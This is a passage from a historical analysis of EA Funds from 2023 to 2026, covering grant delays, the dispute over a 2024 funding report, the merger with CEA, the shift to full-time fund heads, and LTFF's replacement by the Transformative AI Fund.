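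The plan was to hire a chair and new managers in early 2024, run a three-month trial and continue if it went well. EAIF recruited managers that spring, but the Centre for Effective Altruism was still looking for a full-time head for the fund in 2026. A clearer purpose could help applicants decide whether to apply, but EAIF still needed people to read the applications.

### Applicants' complaints about delays

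Applicants complained about slow decisions throughout these years. In a comment on the August 2023 announcement, one wrote that their experience with EA Funds had contributed significantly to the decision to close AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but the mean over its whole history was 54 days because a few applicants waited a very long time. On the application form, applicants were still promised an answer within eight weeks. Zhang accepted criticism that the fund was failing at the basics. Parikh agreed that it should set more accurate expectations, but thought the criticism unfair because other funders in the movement were not clearly faster.

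EAIF had even fewer people. It had five part-time managers in the summer of 2023, three after the separation from Open Philanthropy, and only one, plus Parikh, by the end of the year. That manager doubted that their combined work over the next three months had amounted to more than a quarter of a full-time job.

In October 2023 a psychotherapist applied to EAIF for a grant to offer free sessions. In January Parikh expressed interest in a modified version of the grant, subject to legal review. The applicant took this as approval and stopped accepting new clients. In March, after nearly five months without a final decision, the applicant published an account of the process, having sent 35 emails and counted four missed deadlines. Several other applicants reported similar delays or poor communication.

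Parikh apologised and accepted much of the blame. He explained that grants for mental health support were legally difficult because a charity must show a public benefit, and maintained that he had given target dates, not promises. The applicant then quoted a December email that promised an update within days. Some commenters thought it unwise to have turned clients away before the grant was certain, but only EA Funds knew how uncertain it was.

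Parikh also reported that, across all the funds, people who had applied in the previous 90 days had waited 25 days on average, with a median of 20. Applicants who filled in a feedback form rated the process 4.67 out of 5. These figures are weak evidence about the complaints, because nobody who applied within the last 90 days could have waited five months, and Parikh did not know what share of applicants had filled in the form. One commenter suggested using older applications and reporting how long the slowest ones took, which Parikh thought reasonable.

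In December 2024, LTFF announced a grant round for early 2025, returning to the fixed deadlines it had dropped in 2021. On leaving, Bergal had listed this as an option for a fund that could not find enough staff.

### The 2024 dispute over a report on community funding

A month after the psychotherapist's complaint, Tan (2024) published *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, a study of who paid for work that supports the movement, such as community building and research comparing causes. The Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors, had commissioned it from Tan's organisation, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH). Drawing on interviews and a survey, Tan reported a widespread view that EA Funds' leadership had not performed well and that EAIF was not running smoothly. He thought some of this would be fairly easy to fix, for instance by hiring more staff.

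Zhang replied for EA Funds that the report's claims about the organisation were mostly wrong or misleading. Tan had attributed many views to the leadership based on notes from one informal call with Parikh, and had not checked them before publishing. According to the report, the leadership dismissed research on which causes to prioritise and saw no more uncertainty about funding than at other times. Zhang pointed out that EAIF had made large grants for such research, and that he had himself said in a published appeal that both funds were unusually short of money.

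Tan stood by his notes. Nobody had asked him to keep the call private, and he thought Parikh was more likely to have forgotten a remark than an interviewer was to have completely misunderstood it. Another interviewee had since confirmed, with small changes, that Tan's notes on their conversation were broadly correct. A CEA employee who had once worked under Zhang objected that the question was what EA Funds believed, not what someone had said on a call. Another CEA employee had not known that Tan would publish material from their interview or present it as CEA's view.

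Zhang had the stronger case about the leadership's beliefs. Parikh may well have made the remarks in Tan's notes, but a casual remark is poor evidence of policy when the organisation's grants and public appeals suggest the opposite. Tan should have sent EA Funds a draft. The criticism of EA Funds' performance holds up better, because it did not depend on that call. Zhang argued that EA Funds was faster than most institutional funders, but acknowledged that its decisions were too slow and that EAIF had at times been understaffed. He disputed only that hiring more grantmakers would be easy. Tan answered his point about speed by saying that applicants plan around the timetable a fund gives them. EA Funds had repeatedly missed its own.

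## The merger with CEA and Loïc Watine, 2025 to 2026: full-time heads for the funds

In April 2025 EA Funds and CEA announced that they would merge, just over four years after EA Funds had become independent. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of both, was winding down, so each project needed a new legal home. The two decided to leave as a single organisation under CEA's name, aiming for 1 July.

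Concern about EA Funds' survival seems to have been a large part of the reason for the merger. A charity that raises money and makes grants in several countries is hard to set up and run, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) thought EA Funds was most likely to last inside an organisation already investing in this kind of administration. CEA also wanted the movement to depend less on Open Philanthropy, and EA Funds gave it a way to reach other donors.

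### What the merger changed

Fund managers kept recommending grants, while CEA took over the legal checks that Effective Ventures had carried out. Donations to one fund still could not go to another fund or to CEA's programmes. Open Philanthropy was expected to keep paying EA Funds' running costs, now through its support for CEA, but it had stopped paying for the grants themselves. The next head of EA Funds would report to Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive.

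CEA acknowledged that projects competing with its own might now find it harder to get funding, and that it could not entirely remove fund managers' bias towards their employer. It replied that everyone involved shared the same larger goal, and that it would welcome other funders. This is a weak safeguard, especially for EAIF, which is one of very few funders of the kind of work CEA does.

The move also delayed grants. EA Funds stopped processing new grants from 1 June to 31 July 2025. People could still apply, but anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until at least August. In *Animal Welfare Fund*, Sarek, Dullaghan and colleagues (2026) attributed AWF's slow third quarter to this pause, which the fund's staff spent on strategy.

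EA Funds joined CEA on 1 July as planned, but both were still part of Effective Ventures because the legal separation took longer than expected. In early 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) hoped to leave by the middle of the year, and it had probably left by the autumn. *Transformative AI Fund*, a page on the donation site Every.org, gives the fund's host as "Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc", and in November CEA's *Meet the team* listed three board members. The board's chair runs Animal Charity Evaluators, which also makes grants, and another member co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project, a past AWF grantee. These ties give AWF its own reasons to need a clear conflict-of-interest policy.

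### The search for a director

Soon after announcing the merger, CEA advertised for a Director of EA Funds, with an application deadline of 29 June 2025. EA Funds was moving $10 million to $20 million a year, and CEA wanted someone who could increase that more than tenfold. The existing leaders of EA Funds would stay on during the search. The Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Global Health and Development Fund were in what CEA called "maintenance mode" until they had their own full-time leaders.

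Loïc Watine started in January 2026. He had spent about 15 years at Innovations for Poverty Action, a non-profit that tests which anti-poverty programmes work, where he became Chief Research and Policy Officer. He founded a unit there that advised funders, charities and governments on how to measure their results. Unlike Vollmer and Parikh, he had spent most of his career at a large organisation outside the movement.

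After three months in the job, Watine wrote for EA Funds that each fund needed a dedicated, full-time leader. He valued part-time fund managers for their expertise and contacts, and expected to keep using them. But he thought setting strategy, winning donors' trust, finding promising projects and explaining decisions took more attention than people with other jobs could give. He acknowledged that some applicants had waited too long and that EA Funds had put too little effort into fundraising.

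CEA had held a similar view before Watine arrived. The merger announcement had mentioned hiring more full-time grantmakers, and Parikh had advertised for a full-time LTFF chair in 2023. Watine, however, could point to a fund where this approach appeared to have worked.

### The Animal Welfare Fund as a test case

Watine called AWF the "proof of concept". By his account, it had grown from raising roughly $3 million a year to raising $10 million in just over a year of full-time leadership. Sarek and colleagues described the 2025 total as "more than twice" that of 2024. Going from $3 million to $10 million would have more than tripled it, so the starting figure may have been somewhat higher than $3 million.

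Karolina Sarek, who co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, had been a part-time fund manager at the Animal Welfare Fund (AWF) since 2019. She became its full-time chair in August 2024, according to the EA Animal Welfare Fund (2024). That was eleven months before the merger and seventeen before Watine arrived, so the move to full-time heads began under Parikh. CEA may have helped later, since Sarek told AWF donors when CEA announced the merger that she expected more capacity for fundraising and communications.

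Sarek did several things that could plausibly have brought in money. AWF resumed regular reports on its grants, interviewed donors about what they wanted, began working with organisations that promote effective giving, and published a three-year strategy in 2025. Part-time managers had struggled to find time for such work.

But at about the same time, Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mostly distributes, stopped funding several areas that AWF supported, including shrimp, other invertebrates and wild animals. AWF became the main remaining large funder in some of them, which gave donors a much stronger reason to support it. Sarek, Dullaghan and Sigle (2024) reported in *Ask Us Anything* that by December 2024 AWF also had recommendations from Giving What We Can and Open Philanthropy's farm animal team, and had been among the winners of a donation vote on the Effective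 Altruism Forum. Sarek had been full-time for only four months by then, so although she may have helped to win these endorsements, they probably also reflected the fund's earlier record.

AWF's income had always been volatile, too. According to EA Animal Welfare Fund's *How much extra funding can EA AWF regrant?* (2024), one donor gave about $530,000 in a few months of 2024, more than a sixth of the fund's income in a year when it raises $3 million. The fund's grants rose from $1.7 million in 2020 to $7.4 million in 2022, when its managers were all part-time, and then fell to $3.3 million in 2023. (EA Funds had earlier given a figure of $6.4 million for 2022.) Sarek linked some of the swings to cryptocurrency prices. Given that history, the fund can grow quickly for a year or two without any change in who runs it.

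AWF's grants did not grow as fast as its donations. It recommended 54 grants worth $5.39 million between its 2024 annual report and the end of 2025, less than it had paid out in 2022. The two-month pause is part of the explanation, and the fund may sensibly have kept money back for 2026, when its new strategy called for at least $20 million in grants. It had $8.4 million committed towards that target in November (EA Animal Welfare Fund, 2025). So far, there is better evidence that full-time leadership helped the fund raise money than that it led to more or better grants.

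Sarek's move probably helped, since fundraising was among the tasks that EA Funds had most neglected, but how much of the increase it explains is unknown. The other funds are a poor comparison because CEA had put them in maintenance mode. AWF also hired more staff, so the effect of a full-time leader is hard to separate from the effect of a larger team. By November 2026, AWF had seven people on CEA's staff list, including a director of fundraising.

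### Still no head for EAIF

Watine's next priority was EAIF. Fund managers Harri Besceli and Jamie Harris ran it after the merger. In *Marginal funding at EAIF*, Besceli reported 40 grants worth $1.4 million in 2024, about a tenth of what the fund had granted in 2022. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, its managers increased grantmaking in early 2025 and then reported being short of money.

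In spring 2026 Watine advertised for a Head of EAIF, who would choose the fund's direction, make grants and find donors. Candidates did not need grantmaking experience. EA Funds extended the deadline from 22 April to 3 May, and later advertised the post again with a deadline of 10 August. At the end of November, CEA's staff list still had no Head of EAIF. Someone may have accepted the job but not yet started, though EA Funds does not seem to have announced an appointment.

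The new head would also run Community Building Grants, a CEA programme that pays for professional organisers of local and national effective altruism groups. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head for the EA Infrastructure Fund* (2026), the programme would keep its own budget and process for choosing grants. Watine thought one person could take a more coherent view of what groups needed, since EAIF also supports some of them.

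This would be efficient and would make the job bigger and perhaps more attractive. The drawback is that a group turned down by the programme could end up appealing to the same person at EAIF. Separate budgets would not solve this, because the applicant also needs a second opinion. In 2023 Parikh wanted small projects to have more than one possible funder. Watine himself wrote that EAIF was valuable partly because it could fund work that CEA would not prioritise, and that is harder to do if its head also runs a CEA programme.

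Watine was interested in doing more with GHDF than following GiveWell's recommendations, but did not consider this urgent. One reader raised the old complaint that GHDF took no applications, and added that GiveWell often passed over opportunities too small for the sums it moves. Another, who worked in mental health, suggested funding charities that look promising only if one rejects some of GiveWell's philosophical assumptions. Acting on either comment would require the fund to have its own grantmakers, and EA Funds was already finding it hard to hire them for EAIF.

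### From a new leader for LTFF to a new fund

At first EA Funds planned to keep LTFF but change its leadership. Watine's spring post originally said he was hiring a full-time leader who would develop a new strategy and, by default, rename the fund. CEA had mentioned a similar plan at the start of the year. The post was later edited to say that the new leader would run grantmaking on global catastrophic risks, with LTFF remaining active "in this transition period". The new wording no longer committed EA Funds to keeping LTFF.

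LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), launched on 11 August 2026, according to its EA Forum page. Parikh announced the same day that he and LTFF's other managers were stepping back and closing the fund. LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. TAIF would take over much of its work under Lowe Lundin, who had run an AI safety consultancy and the AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation. Lundin had also led the Meta Charity Funders, the donors who commissioned the critical report on EA Funds in 2024.

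In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that the new team would not keep the old name because LTFF's record, he thought, mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and donors should assess their successors afresh. According to Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund*, the organisation likewise did not extend its endorsement of LTFF to TAIF. It had relied on LTFF for its recommendations after evaluating it in 2023, and expected to evaluate TAIF in early 2027.

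TAIF's scope is narrower than LTFF's stated scope. It mainly funds technical AI safety and AI governance, and covers biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. It also considers grants on subjects such as whether digital minds could have experiences that matter morally, but expects to make few of them. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, most grants will be between $10,000 and $150,000.

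### Part-time or full-time grantmakers

Some of Parikh's reasons for leaving were also arguments against the model Watine was building. He doubted that a shortage of evaluation time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the field more urgently needed people who could notice important ideas others had missed and act on them quickly. Full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this, he thought, because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. Few understand any area deeply without years of prior experience, and their past commitments make it hard to change direction. LTFF had therefore relied on people who mostly did the kind of work it funded and made grants on the side.

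Parikh also had more personal reasons. LTFF's managers had other work that they considered more valuable, and other funders had set up large AI safety programmes since 2017. Some of the grants that excited him most had been legally complicated, for instance because they went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics. These grants took disproportionate time and created risks for CEA, and he had begun to limit what he would consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work within it. He added that TAIF could still make such grants and that CEA was trying to make them easier.

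Lundin wrote for EA Funds that someone with an idea for an organisation often has to choose between months of uncertain fundraising and a secure job or a PhD, so a slow answer can mean the project never happens. A first grant of $25,000 may decide whether a pilot goes ahead, but many large funders do not make grants that small. He expected a full-time team to reply faster and more reliably.

He thought the need was pressing because much more money was coming. He cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. Existing organisations could not absorb nearly that much, and new ones take time to grow, so a funder who wants good places to give in a few years has to fund small new projects now. The argument depends on a forecast, but small grants to new projects could still be worthwhile if much less money arrived.

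Parikh accepted Lundin's point that grantmaking inside CEA, especially on many small applications, benefits greatly from staff who concentrate on it, and LTFF's own delays support this. Parikh's claim about judgement is harder to test, since nobody appears to have compared the results of grants chosen by full-time and part-time managers in the same field. Full-time grantmakers can have practical experience too, as Sarek and Lundin had both started organisations before taking up the work, but such knowledge goes out of date once someone stops using it. In AI that could happen within months, which makes Parikh's worry more serious for TAIF than for AWF. Lundin could reduce the problem by having part-time practitioners assess applications in their own areas and leaving the rest to full-time staff.

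### The remaining money

LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and gave about $0.9 million to TAIF so it could make grants before raising its own money. Giving What We Can considered the gift to TAIF a good sign, since LTFF's managers could have spent the money themselves.

Some of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of LTFF's managers. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how much. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from funders including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. LTFF forwarded nearly all the applications that applicants had agreed to share.

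Habryka was thus part of the group that decided to send LTFF's money to his own platform. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its fees on the contribution, which would have totalled 5%, or at most about $140,000. One reader welcomed the waiver but said the larger risk was bias in who received grants, because many recipients in such a small field would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was unavoidable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

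The reader was right that the fees were the smaller problem. Lightcone Commons also gained a funder for its first round, which is valuable to a new platform regardless of its fees. Parikh did not explain how the managers had handled Habryka's part in the decision, or whether evaluators would recuse themselves when they knew an applicant well. Donors had at least some protection because several of the managers they had originally trusted would take part in the round.

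Parikh stayed on as an adviser to TAIF, hoping to pass on what LTFF had learned. Other former managers planned to continue making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, so applicants could still reach people who worked the way Parikh preferred.

### TAIF's first months

Lundin did not promise a response time at launch, and warned that replies would be slower at first. He asked donors to judge TAIF by its quarterly reports, the first of which was due before the end of 2026. That first report does not seem to have come out by early December.

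The full-time team was also still small. Lundin had advertised for a second grantmaker, but at the end of November he was the only person listed under TAIF on CEA's staff list. A colleague who joined to support all of EA Funds could take on some of the administration. Until the second grantmaker starts, TAIF depends on one person to evaluate applications, find donors and write the reports, much as LTFF came to depend on Parikh.
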